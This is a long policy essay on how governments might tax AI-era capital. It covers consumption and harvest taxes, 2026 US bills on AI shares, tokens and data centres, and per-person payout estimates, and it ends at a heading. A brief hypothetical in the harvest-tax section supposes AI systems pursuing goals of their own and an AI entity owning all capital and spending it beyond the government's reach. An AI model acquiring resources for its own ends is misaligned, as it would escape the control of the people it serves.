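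In a hypothetical economy that produces 100 units of consumption a year, one person owns everything and the only other person owns nothing. The government taxes spending and splits the revenue equally between them. The poorer person can consume 10 units with a 25% tax, 25 units with a 100% tax, and 45 units with a 900% tax. As the rate rises without limit, the two approach equal shares, and the owner still has the same incentive to invest.

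No government could collect a tax of 900%. People would trade on the black market or do tasks themselves that a machine could do better. Korinek and Lockwood give the example of washing dishes by hand because the tax has made dishwashers expensive. They calculate that replacing every American tax with a single tax on spending would require a rate of about 37.5% just to fund what governments already do. Once a government has raised the spending tax as high as it can, some tax on the normal return becomes worthwhile, because a small one redistributes money from the start and at first hardly affects saving.

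Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect AI software to become so plentiful that the chips and robots it runs on limit growth, and the owners of that hardware to end up with nearly all income. They recommend either a basic income funded by taxes on capital or a direct stake in the capital for everyone. But they deliberately leave open how people decide to save, so their framework can't measure how much harm a capital tax would do by slowing growth, which is why Korinek and Lockwood prefer to tax spending. The choice between taxing capital and taxing spending therefore depends largely on how high a spending tax a government can actually collect. If the limit is around 40%, I think taxing capital as well would be hard to avoid.

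### When the owners reinvest nearly everything

A tax on spending reaches wealth only when somebody spends it, so an owner who reinvests almost everything pays almost nothing. Korinek and Lockwood give several ways this could happen. For example, a few people might own the AI industry and already consume all they want, or AI systems might pursue goals of their own, such as building ever more data centres. *Position* (2026), a paper on token taxes, leaves this stage out because it occurs only in the most extreme forecasts. That is true of AI systems owning the economy, but less true of very rich owners consuming a tiny part of their income, since some already do.

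Korinek and Lockwood compare the government's problem to harvesting a growing tree. If it takes too much now, there will be less to take later. In the model, an AI entity owns all the capital, K. Each year the capital produces a total of AK, which includes whatever capital has not worn out. The entity spends a fixed fraction of this on its own goals, out of the government's reach, and a multiple G of the original capital remains. The government takes a share τ of that and pays it out for people to consume, and the entity reinvests the rest. So in year t,

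K(t) = K(0) × ((1 − τ)G)^t, and people consume τ × G × K(t).

With log utility, the government maximises the sum over all years of β^t times the logarithm of consumption. The logarithm of consumption in year t is ln τ + t × ln(1 − τ), plus terms that the tax doesn't affect. Since the sum of β^t is 1/(1 − β) and the sum of t × β^t is β/(1 − β)², the government has to maximise

ln τ/(1 − β) + β × ln(1 − τ)/(1 − β)².

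Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − τ)(1 − β) = βτ, so τ = 1 − β. Common estimates are that people discount the future by about 4% a year, which makes β about 0.96 and the tax about 4%. Straub and Werning's formula for log utility gives the same rate, for much the same reason. When owners save a fixed fraction whatever the tax, the government can treat their capital like a savings account and draw on it at whatever pace suits the public.

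A 4% tax on the whole stock of capital can take a much larger share of its growth. If $100 of capital would grow to $120 in a year untaxed, the government takes 4% of the $120, or $4.80, which is 24% of the $20 of growth. Many countries tax company profits at about that rate, but they let companies deduct interest and the cost of worn-out equipment, which leaves much of the normal return untaxed. The harvest tax would be meant to tax that return.

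The result depends on the assumption of log utility. Korinek and Lockwood also try an intertemporal elasticity of 0.5, which they consider more realistic. People are then less willing to put off consumption for the sake of descendants who will be much richer anyway, and the best rate rises to about 11%. A tax at that rate takes $12.67 of the $20 of growth, or about 63%.

At the 4% rate, the capital grows by about 15% a year, and at the 11% rate by about 7%. The higher rate pays people more than twice as much in the first year, but after about 14 years the lower rate pays more each year. After 30 years, the lower rate pays out $335 a year for each $100 of original capital, and the higher one $106. Which is better depends on how much the people alive now should give up for those who come later, which economics can't settle.

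The rule also assumes that the government can collect the tax. The AI entity in the model controls every machine and makes every investment decision, yet it pays the tax each year without trying to hide anything. It also doesn't shift money from taxable investment to its own untaxable projects in response to the tax, because the model gives it log utility too. An owner more sensitive to tax would shift some of the money, and the best rate would be lower.

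The model also has only one economy, so capital cannot leave. In reality, a country that took 4% of its capital every year might drive that capital abroad, as discussed in *Could the firms or their owners move out of reach, and which countries would collect?* Growiec and colleagues point out that when foreigners own a country's AI, its people lose the income just as they would if it went to an autonomous AI. Such a country could face much of the AI-dominated stage while AI was still an ordinary tool with human owners.

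### Promises about future taxes

Korinek and Lockwood look for one tax rate that never changes. A real government can change the rate every year, and investors know it. Hemel (2024) builds a theory of capital taxes around this problem in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*.

Hemel begins with two famous results that seem to contradict each other. In 1976 the economists Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz imagined a government setting taxes before anyone had saved anything. It taxes well-paid people as heavily as it can without driving them into easier jobs. If it also taxes their savings, the well-paid jobs become less attractive, so it has to cut the tax on wages by more than the new tax brings in. The poor end up with less, so the best tax on savings is zero. Four years later Stanley Fischer considered the same government after everyone had finished saving. The savings already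 exist, so taking them discourages nobody, and the best tax is 100%.

Governments always face both existing fortunes and investment still to come. In theory, they should tax existing wealth heavily once and promise never to do it again. Japan imposed a one-off wealth tax in 1946–47, after the Second World War, with a top rate of 90%. In ordinary times, though, few investors would believe a promise not to repeat such a tax. In 1999 Donald Trump, then a businessman considering a run for president, proposed a one-off 14.25% wealth tax on the richest 1% of households to pay off the federal debt, but it was never enacted.

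AI makes the problem worse because the companies spend so much before they earn it back. If investors expect a windfall tax, they will build fewer data centres, even though taxing the owners appears to have no economic cost once the data centres are built.

Promising low taxes may not reassure investors. If inequality keeps growing, they may conclude that voters will eventually impose a confiscatory tax, and they may invest less as a result. Hemel calls this the "shadow tax of inequality". A moderate tax on capital now could then encourage investment by making the confiscatory one less likely. Dario Amodei makes the same argument when he warns billionaires about a tax designed by a mob. The strength of the effect is hard to estimate because fear of future taxes doesn't appear in accounts, and the effect disappears if investors expect the rich to control politics.

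Other economists have found reasons to tax savings that don't depend on fear. Stiglitz himself argued in *Pareto efficient taxation and expenditures* (2018) that a zero rate in the long run does not hold in general. In *Law and the New Dynamic Public Finance* (2026), Hemel reviews newer models that allow people's earning power to change over their lives, which can also favour a tax on income from capital. One reason is that highly paid people who save a lot may retire early, and taxing their savings keeps them at work. That reason would vanish in an economy that didn't need their work, and it never justified much of a tax anyway. One estimate Hemel cites, based on differences in how much people like to save, puts the best tax at 2% of capital income on average, or roughly 0.1% of wealth a year, which is one-fortieth of Korinek and Lockwood's harvest tax.

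Hemel's account also supports taxing spending first. Introducing a value-added tax is in effect a one-off levy on existing wealth, because people who saved before the tax have to pay it when they spend. Yet most countries introduced one without frightening investors. Hemel argues that this is because the machinery for taxing sales is of little use for seizing fortunes, and the money it raises gives governments less reason to try. To collect a tax on the stock of capital, by contrast, a government has to know who owns what and how much it is worth, which makes it easier to confiscate it all.

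## What exactly could be taxed: profits, shares, tokens or chips?

A tax has to be charged on something officials can count. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sets out options from a sales tax on data centres to a surcharge on employers for displaced workers. The bills and company plans of 2026 mostly tax AI firms' profits, their shares, their tokens, or the chips and data centres they run on. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word, and AI companies bill many of their customers by the token.

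### Profits

Governments already tax profits through the corporate income tax, which is 21% in the United States. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay none of it because they aren't profitable. The companies that supply and distribute AI are profitable but pay far less than 21%. Ramzanali cites effective rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, Google's owner, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon.

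Part of that gap is timing. American companies can deduct the whole cost of chips and other equipment in the year they buy them, a rule called 100% bonus depreciation. A company that buys more every year keeps postponing its tax. The tax comes due once the spending levels off, if the investments turn out to be profitable.

To compare the possible profit taxes, suppose someone spends $100 on equipment that wears out completely in a year. The normal return is 8% and the tax rate is 50%. An ordinary profits tax lets the owner deduct the $100 only as the equipment wears out, so it takes half of whatever comes back above $100. An excess profits tax takes half of whatever comes back above $108. A cash-flow tax lets the owner deduct the full $100 at the start, then takes half of everything that comes back.

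| What the $100 becomes | Owner's return, no tax | Ordinary profits tax | Excess profits tax | Cash-flow tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $130 | 30% | 15% | 19% | 30% |
| $108 | 8% | 4% | 8% | 8% |
| $60 | −40% | −40% | −40% | −40%, on half the money |

When the investment pays back $130, the owner under the cash-flow tax keeps $65. The owner put in only $50 after the deduction, so the return is still 30%. The government also gets $65, on the $50 it contributed through the deduction. That $50 would have grown to $54 at the normal return, so the government gains $11. An excess profits tax on the same investment also raises $11, half of the $22 above the normal return.

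The results differ when an investment fails. If a $100 investment returns $60, the government bears half of the $40 loss under a cash-flow tax and none of it under an excess profits tax, unless the law lets the loss offset other profits.

An excess profits tax also needs a figure for the capital that earns the normal return, which is hard to work out for AI firms. Nvidia pays other companies to make its chips, so it owns little machinery for its size. A formula that exempted only an 8% return on its machinery would treat nearly all its profit as excess. Much of its investment has gone into chip design, but accounting rules usually treat research as an expense in the year it is done, so little of that spending appears among the company's assets. A cash-flow tax doesn't need the figure, because it is based only on money coming in and going out.

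Like a cash-flow tax, American law already lets companies write off equipment at once. But companies can also deduct interest, within limits, and the two deductions together can turn the tax into a subsidy. Suppose a company borrows $100 at 8% and buys equipment that returns $108 a year later, just enough to repay the lender. At a 21% tax rate, the write-off saves the company $21 immediately, which it can invest at 8% to have $22.68 after a year. It then owes 21% of $108, which is also $22.68, but deducting the $8 of interest cuts that bill by $1.68, so the company comes out $1.68 ahead.

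Two Democratic plans would abolish the write-off for data centres, as Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Senator Mark Warner put one in a bill in July 2026, and Senator Ron Wyden's staff published the other in August. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours low and uniform taxes, opposes both. It wants every industry to recover its investment costs on the same terms, and thinks taxing the resulting profits is a better way to capture the gains from AI.

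The Tax Foundation has the better argument on the write-off itself. Companies also deduct wages immediately, so an immediate deduction for machines doesn't by itself favour machines over people. Abolishing it would not raise much revenue. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would reduce its value from $21 to about $18 per $100 of chips, at an 8% interest rate, which adds about 3% to the cost of a chip. Ending the interest deduction instead would remove the subsidy and leave something close to a cash-flow tax, but that would still collect nothing from a company that spends more than it earns.

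### Shares

A government can tax a company that makes no profit by accepting payment in shares. The company issues new shares to the state, so every existing shareholder owns a smaller part of the company. The company needs no cash, and nobody has to work out what it is worth, because 2.5% of its shares is 2.5% of the company at any price.

Under Altman's plan for a 2.5% yearly tax, the original owners' share of the company falls to 0.975^n after n years, which is 78% after ten years, half after about 27, and 28% after fifty. Their holding can still gain value, growing by about 4.3% a year if the company's value grows by 7%. But the tax takes more than a third of their return whether the company earns rent or just a normal return, so it has the compounding problem of other taxes on capital.

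Borrowing is the easiest way to reduce Altman's 2.5% tax on the value of a company's shares. A business worth $100 that has no debt pays $2.50. The same business with $60 of debt has shares worth only $40 and pays $1. Since the tax starts at a certain company size, owners could also avoid it by splitting a large company into several small ones, and it would discourage growth in companies near that size.

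In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz propose another version of a tax paid in shares, for companies that make generative AI. They want the public to be part-owners because the companies trained their models on people's work without asking, and because owners have a say in how a company behaves. Their reasons suit shares that carry votes.

### The Sanders bill

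In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders published the text of a much larger tax on shares. Under the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, an AI company would pay once, by issuing enough new shares to give the Treasury half of the company. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100. It would have to do this for each class of shares, so if the founders held special shares with extra votes, the Treasury would get the same number of them. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

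This tax would apply to any company or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI models above a certain size, AI data centres, the chips and equipment that go into them, or robots that use AI. Nvidia would owe half of its shares, and a maker of warehouse robots might too. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described it as a tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the section that sets the tax names no companies.

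Companies that also do other things would have 90 days to separate their AI business from the rest. This would cover Google and Meta, which a narrow tax on model developers misses, but the separation would be drastic. Google would have to put its models, AI chips and data centres into a company that had no other business and no shareholder with any other business.

A start-up owes nothing until it takes in $200 million, and then it owes half the company. Each company pays only once, but the tax is permanent for the industry because every company that later crosses the threshold must also pay. Investors in a small AI firm would expect to lose half of it if it succeeded and to get no help if it failed, as they would under an excess profits tax with no allowance for losses.

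The bill also taxes new investment, because a company must give the Treasury one free share for every share it issues later. This rule stops the company from shrinking the Treasury's half to almost nothing by issuing many cheap shares to friendly buyers, but it applies equally to shares sold at full price.

Suppose an AI firm is worth $200 billion after paying the tax, and the Treasury and the private shareholders each own half. The firm then sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre, and the Treasury gets enough free shares to keep its half. If the data centre is worth what it cost, the firm is now worth $210 billion and the private half is worth $105 billion. The buyers insist on shares worth the $10 billion they paid, which leaves $95 billion for the original private shareholders. They have lost $5 billion even though the investment was sound, and would break even only if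 the data centre were worth $20 billion.

When an investment is funded by selling new shares, this rule gives the government half of what it produces, but the government bears none of the cost. A 50% cash-flow tax also takes half, but the government bears half of the cost. A firm can avoid the rule by borrowing or reinvesting its own profits, because it then issues no shares and the Treasury, as half-owner, bears half the cost. The rule therefore falls most heavily on young companies that have no profits and can't borrow cheaply. It would also have required Anthropic to give away a share for every new one it sold when it went public in November 2026.

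Shares issued as staff pay count as well. If a company pays an engineer $1 million in cash, the private owners and the Treasury each lose half of it. If it pays in new shares, the private owners lose the whole million. The simplest fix would be to exempt shares that a company sells at the market price. Such sales reduce the Treasury's percentage but not the value of its stake. In the example, it would own 47.6% of a firm worth $210 billion, which is still $100 billion.

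Sanders wants control as well as money. A seven-member commission, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the Treasury's shares and fill as many board seats as those votes could win. The bill directs the commissioners to promote workers' welfare, public safety, competition, the environment and solvency, and protects the directors they choose from lawsuits if pursuing these goals costs shareholders money. Sanders told reporters that board members could block decisions that would destroy large numbers of jobs. Those powers may be worth having, but a board that turned down profitable work would also reduce the fund's income.

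The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year without having to sell shares. Sanders expects dividends to provide the cash, but has conceded that many AI firms have no profits to pay them from. Because private shareholders would receive the same dividend per share as the Treasury, a company worth $1 trillion would have to pay out $50 billion to give the fund $25 billion.

### Could Congress take shares as a tax?

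Companies or their shareholders may challenge the Sanders bill as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), which does not give the grounds. The two most likely grounds are the Constitution's clauses on direct taxes and on the taking of property.

The Constitution requires Congress to divide any direct tax, other than an income tax, among the states by population. A state with a tenth of the people must supply a tenth of the money, even if it has no AI companies. A tax on AI firms' shares could not work that way. An excise, which is a tax on an activity, only has to follow the same rules throughout the country. The bill describes its tax as an excise on "systemically important AI activity". Opponents would argue that it is really a tax on owning the company, because the amount depends on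 how many shares the company has. Supporters could point out that in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an excise on doing business as a corporation, even though the amount depended on the corporation's income.

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without fair compensation. Courts have generally held that a tax is not a taking, so the dispute would be about whether a demand for half a company is a tax. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* defends payment in shares by citing a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The Court regarded the shells as ordinary articles of commerce, much like cash.

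The case shows that a government can collect a tax in something other than money. It offers little guidance on taking voting rights, since Maryland's shells did not give the state any power over the oyster companies. A tax paid in non-voting shares would look less like a seizure and more like Maryland's tax. Altman's version has a different weakness, because a yearly charge on a company's value looks a lot like a property tax, the standard example of a direct tax. It is unclear how the courts would rule on either.

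### Tokens

Bill Gates wanted to tax robots in 2017, and in August 2026 he called for a tax on AI tokens as well. Gale's objection that nobody can define a robot is weaker for tokens, because AI companies already meter their customers' use. Representative Greg Casar makes this point in The American Prospect. Osmonbekov reports that Amodei has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use, and that Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, was willing to pay 10% on tokens. Tom Steyer, a Democratic candidate for governor of California, also proposed a token tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

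The most detailed version is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, all Democrats, introduced in the U.S. Congress on 6 August. A large AI company would pay either 2% of the market value of its tokens or 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain deals with its own affiliates, whichever is higher. Both rates would rise with unemployment once it passed 5%. The money would fund jobs in areas such as house building, child care and elder care, rather than payments to everyone.

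Casar explained in an interview reproduced by TaxProf Blog that the double test stops companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token. Its effect on companies that charge little or nothing for tokens may matter more. A company that sells tokens at their market price owes 3% of its revenue, and the token measure takes over only if it charges less than two thirds of that price. For example, a company that charges $60 for tokens worth $100 owes $2.00, because 3% of its revenue is only $1.80. A company that gives its chatbot away and earns its money from advertising would have little AI revenue, but would still owe 2% of the value of every answer. This assumes that the bill taxes all the tokens a model processes, not just the ones a company sells, which is how PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, describes it.

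A fixed tax per token would take up a larger share of the price as tokens got cheaper. A tax of $1 per million tokens would be 10% if a million tokens cost $10. If the price then fell by 92%, as OpenAI's did in less than two years, a million tokens would cost 80 cents and the tax would be 125%. Casar's bill instead charges a percentage of the price, so the tax stays in proportion, but its revenue shrinks whenever prices fall faster than use grows.

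The Office of Rep. Greg Casar, in *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), presents the token tax as a way to save jobs, because it would help offset the tax break that companies get when they automate. At 3%, it would save few jobs. An insurer that can process a claim with $5 of computing, instead of paying a person $100, would pay $5.15 with the tax. The tax would have to be 1,900% for the computing to cost as much as the person. If the insurer automated the claim, the US government would collect 15 cents in token tax instead of about $15 in payroll taxes on the person's wages.

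This supports Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, whom Leddy cites. They argue that a specific tax on AI would do far less than its supporters hope and would slow adoption, and that Congress should instead reform the taxation of capital in general. The best reply is that Casar's rates rise with unemployment, so the tax would raise more when people needed it. But that helps only if the rates rise steeply, and it does nothing for people who keep their jobs on lower pay.

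### Business use and final use

The effect of a token tax depends on who uses the tokens. A person who asks a chatbot to plan a holiday is a final user, and a tax on those tokens is a tax on spending, like value-added tax. An insurer that uses tokens to process claims is a business user, and a tax on its tokens is a tax on a tool. Most governments with a value-added tax refund the tax businesses pay on their supplies. Without refunds, a product that passes through several companies is taxed at every stage, and a company can cut its tax bill by producing its own supplies.

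AI gives companies an easy way to do that. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. An insurer that ran one itself would buy no tokens. Under Casar's bill, a company that deploys such a model pays only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. That brings back much of the trouble with defining a robot, since an insurer could say that its model improved the service and that its payroll shrank for other reasons.

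A tax on business use of AI can protect jobs while people still need them. If a person could do a task for $5.10 and AI could do it for $5, a 3% tax would raise the cost of using AI to $5.15, making the person cheaper. Casar would count that as a success. In an economy where AI did nearly all the work, there would be no job to save, and the tax would only push companies into more expensive ways of making things.

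A tax on final use avoids this harm but has a small base. People would get most of the benefit of AI through other purchases, such as cheaper insurance, which a tax on chatbot subscriptions would miss. A general tax on spending would cover those purchases, which is a strong argument for the approach Korinek and Lockwood prefer.

*Position* gives two practical advantages of token taxes. Governments could enforce them by monitoring AI computing, which safety researchers have already worked on, and could collect them where people use AI. A country with no AI firms could therefore tax the use of foreign models. A value-added tax on imported services can do the same, but the United States doesn't have one, and a tax at the point of sale might be quicker to set up there.

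### Chips, data centres and electricity

Data centres are hard to hide, which makes them tempting to tax. Wyden's plan includes a tax on the gross receipts of companies that operate data centres in the United States. Representative Andrea Salinas introduced a bill to charge one cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity used by data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed use. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year would owe about $8.8 million.

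A tax on electricity makes sense as a charge for the strain data centres put on the grid. But it is a flawed way to share the gains from AI, because it rises with power use and not with profit. If new chips did twice as much work with the same electricity, the tax on each task would halve, however much money the work brought in. The tax would also apply to data centres that had nothing to do with AI.

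Ramzanali's list includes taxes on chips, such as a computer equipment tax or a tariff. These act as a tax on investment. With a 10% tax, a $100 chip costs its owner $110, and the owner needs a normal return on the full $110. If AI and robots came to make most of the next generation of chips and robots, the tax would apply again to each generation, so its cost would build up and slow growth. A token tax on business use has the same drawback.

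The Tax Foundation's main objection to the Warner and Wyden plans is that they would penalise investment in the United States but not abroad, which could drive data centres out of the country. Scott Lincicome of the libertarian Cato Institute has a similar worry about blocking data centres. But he also wants to end every subsidy for them, including state and local ones, and predicts that companies will build them anyway because demand in the United States is so strong. Losing a dollar of subsidy costs a company the same as paying another dollar of tax. If Lincicome is right about subsidies, a tax of about the same size would not drive data centres away either. The section *Could the firms or their owners move out of reach, and which countries would collect?* takes up the harder question of how much further a government could go.

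### Stakes without a tax

Some AI firms may hand over shares voluntarily. OpenAI's April paper suggested a public wealth fund with a stake for every citizen. By July, Altman was reportedly floating the idea that the leading AI companies should each give 5% of their equity to an American fund (Moon 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). The tax Altman proposed in 2021 would have collected about the same share in its first two years.

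The Trump administration was interested too. Roll Call reported that in June President Trump spoke of "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public". The administration was reportedly in talks with OpenAI about a stake, but the two had not settled the details (Chen, 2026). The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had still published no details by July.

A gift of shares avoids the constitutional problem, since nobody can complain of losing property they gave away. But it binds only the companies that agree to it, and a newcomer that overtook them would owe nothing. A 5% stake would also put the government in an awkward position, with few votes but a financial interest in the success of companies whose safety rules it was writing. *Would the owners block the tax?* discusses the windfall clause, another voluntary promise, which would commit a company to share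 very large future profits.

### Where the bills stood in late 2026

Senator Mark Kelly introduced the newest of these bills on 24 September 2026. It would tax AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies and spend the money on programmes for workers and higher unemployment benefits (Bramwell 2026, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*). The Tax Foundation noted that Kelly's original plan had not specified how the tax would work. Wyden planned to publish a fuller draft of the data-centre tax in the autumn.

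The House sent Casar's bill to two committees, and PRIA lists no recorded vote on it. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any of these bills that has not passed by then will lapse, and its sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

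## How much money could it raise for each person?

The Sanders bill, which would put half of every large AI company into a public fund, is the biggest of the 2026 proposals. At June 2026 share prices, it would pay each American about $1,000 a year. According to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay out 5% a year, which is $350 billion, or $1,029 for each of 340 million people. The federal corporate income tax already raises about as much from companies in all industries. The U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) shows $293 billion from that tax between October 2025 and July 2026, or roughly $1,000 a person over a full year.

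The cheque would probably be smaller, because the U.S. Senate text subtracts the cost of running the fund and lets Congress spend the money on health care, education and housing as well as on direct payments. The fund would also depend on dividends from AI companies, which may not have the cash to pay them. Schena (2026) points out in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* that these companies need a lot of cash. Since private shareholders would get half of any dividend, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to get its $350 billion. Nvidia's entire profit was running at about $261 billion a year in autumn 2026.

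The fund would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any loss in value. Sanders's office also says the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, but if share prices halved, the payment would drop to about $515.

A single firm would provide little money for each of 340 million people. Half of a company worth $1.75 trillion is $875 billion, and paying out 5% of that each year would give each person $129. Altman's 2.5% yearly equity tax would raise the same amount from this firm in its first year, since 5% of a half is 2.5% of the whole. But the government would receive shares and would have to sell them all to pay the $129. If it kept them and paid out 5% of their value each year, each person would get about $6 after the first year and $58 after the tenth, assuming the firm's value stayed the same.

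Voluntary stakes would raise even less. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion, which it calls meaningful to the federal government. A 5% payout on that stake would give each person $9 a year.

### Why share prices are a poor guide

All these estimates start from share prices, and a share price is roughly what investors expect to receive after tax. When a government announces a new tax, the price falls before the government collects anything.

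Suppose a firm pays its shareholders $100 billion a year, the payments grow by 5% a year, and investors want an 8% return. Without the tax, its shares are worth $100 billion ÷ (0.08 − 0.05), or $3.33 trillion, and 2.5% of that is $83 billion. But a 2.5% equity tax shrinks each shareholder's part of the company by 2.5% a year, so investors would pay only $100 billion ÷ (0.08 + 0.025 − 0.05), or $1.82 trillion, and the tax would raise $45 billion. The share price falls by 45%, but Altman allowed for a fall of only 15%. If the firm weren't growing, the price would fall by 24%. Investors price AI firms for growth, so the estimates for AI firms are the most likely to be too high.

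A one-off tax like the Sanders bill doesn't have this yearly drag, but investors would still reprice the shares. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argues in *An End to AI Competition* that government directors would pursue political goals and slow the companies' development of new products. If investors agreed, they would pay less for the shares, and $7 trillion would be an overestimate from the first day. Today's prices also reflect investors' guesses about whether the bill will pass. If they thought it had a one in ten chance of passing and halving their holdings, prices would already be about 5% lower than without the bill.

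The Sanders payout would also fall quickly if share prices crashed, because it depends on the average price over a single year. The Congressional Research Service reported in August 2026 that eight companies with large AI businesses made up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and that American shares were historically expensive relative to profits. It compared the AI boom with the British railway mania of the 1840s and the dot-com boom of the 1990s, both of which ended in a crash. For companies with no listed shares, the Treasury could use the price of the most recent private sale, which may have involved a tiny part of the company.

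Selling shares in bulk would also lower their price. A fund that had to sell $350 billion of AI shares every year would compete for investors' money with the AI companies, which would be trying to raise funds themselves. The Congressional Research Service estimates that AI investment in the United States will be close to $600 billion in 2026.

### If AI does most of the work

For an economy that doesn't exist yet, it is better to start from income than from share prices:

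payment per person = t × s × κ × Y / N

Here t is the tax rate on AI firms' income, s is the AI firms' share of all capital income, κ is capital's share of national income, Y is national income and N is the population. Suppose that American national income is $60 trillion, about twice the size of the economy in 2026, and that 90% of it goes to capital. If AI firms earn half of that capital income, they earn $27 trillion. A 30% tax would then raise $8.1 trillion, or about $23,800 for each of 340 million people.

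The table changes one term at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Term | Low value | Payment | High value | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National income, Y | $30 trillion | $11,900 | $300 trillion | $119,000 |
| Capital share, κ | 0.5 | $13,200 | 1 | $26,500 |
| AI firms' share of capital income, s | 0.05 | $2,400 | 0.9 | $42,900 |
| Tax rate, t | 0.1 | $7,900 | 0.5 | $39,700 |

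Doubling any term doubles the payment, so the terms that matter most are those that could plausibly change the most. The capital share matters least, because it can't rise much further once AI does most of the work. Growth could matter enormously, but a government can't choose the growth rate. The AI firms' share of capital income is the most uncertain, because competition could hold down their profits and leave the gains to the companies that use AI. In 2026, Nvidia's operating income was about 2% of American capital income.

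A government can avoid that uncertainty by taxing all capital income instead of just the AI firms' share. Then s is 1, and a 15% rate raises the same $23,800 that a 30% tax on AI firms would raise if they earned half of all capital income. If the government taxed only the AI firms' rent, and rent were a third of their income, the rate would have to be 90% to raise as much.

The estimate also assumes that the firms actually pay 30%. If they paid the 3.6% that Ramzanali calculated for Meta, each person would get about $2,900. Federal corporate tax revenue has been shrinking during the AI boom. It was $86 billion, or 24%, lower in the nine months to June 2026 than a year earlier, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). The immediate write-off for chips and other equipment probably explains much of the drop.

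Wear and tear could reduce the payment further. The formula uses national income minus the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, and an economy that runs on chips and robots would have a lot to replace. If $60 trillion were the total before subtracting that cost, and replacement cost $15 trillion, capital income would be $39 trillion instead of $54 trillion and the payment would fall to $17,200.

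The amount per person depends on who is eligible. The $8.1 trillion comes to $32,400 each if it is shared among 250 million adults, as in Altman's plan, but only about $1,000 each if it is shared among the world's eight billion people.

### Replacing the taxes on wages

Before the new tax can fund payments to people, it has to replace the tax revenue the government loses when wages shrink. Federal revenue was $5.40 trillion in the year to September 2026 and spending was $7.40 trillion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026). The Treasury's figures for the first ten months show where the revenue came from. The last column assumes that the mix stayed the same in the other two months.

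| Source | October 2025 to July 2026 | Share of revenue | Estimate for the full year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual income tax | $2,369 billion | 53% | $2.85 trillion |
| Payroll taxes and other social insurance | $1,523 billion | 34% | $1.83 trillion |
| Corporate income tax | $293 billion | 7% | $0.35 trillion |
| Customs, excise and everything else | $301 billion | 7% | $0.36 trillion |

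Payroll taxes and the four fifths of income tax that comes from wages and pensions add up to $4.1 trillion, or about $12,000 a person. A rough check uses the taxes that employers and others withhold before paying people. These made up $550 billion of the $630 billion of income and payroll taxes in October and November 2025, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for November 2025* (2025). Applying that proportion to the whole year also gives $4.1 trillion, though those two months don't include the spring filing season.

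The government would still collect some tax on labour income. Labour now gets about 55% of a $30 trillion economy, or $16.5 trillion, and federal taxes take about a quarter of that. With a capital share of 90%, people would still earn $6 trillion from work, which would bring in $1.5 trillion at the same rate. The government would lose the other $2.6 trillion, and somewhat more if lower pay put people in lower tax bands. It was also borrowing $2 trillion a year in 2026. If it wanted to stop, the calculation would be as follows.

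| | Total | Per person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% tax on AI firms | $8.1 trillion | $23,800 |
| Lost taxes on wages | −$2.6 trillion | −$7,600 |
| Ending the deficit | −$2.0 trillion | −$5,900 |
| Left to pay out | $3.5 trillion | $10,300 |

Under these assumptions, AI firms would have to earn 16% of all capital income for their tax to replace the lost wage taxes, and 28% for it to close the deficit as well. Below 28%, the revenue would all go to existing programmes, leaving nothing to share out.

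Federal taxes that don't depend on wages raise about $1.3 trillion a year. If that revenue doubled along with the economy, it would add $3,800 a person, minus whatever the AI firms were already paying. But the federal government owes more than $40 trillion, and lenders would probably want higher interest rates if AI made investment much more profitable. Each extra percentage point would eventually cost $400 billion a year, or about $1,200 a person. State and local governments would also lose revenue, because some of the roughly $2 trillion a year they collect comes from wages.

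The payment could be larger if it replaced existing benefits. Social Security, the federal pension and disability scheme, cost $1.38 trillion in those ten months. But using that money to pay everyone an equal amount would mostly shift it from pensioners to younger people.

### What the payment would buy

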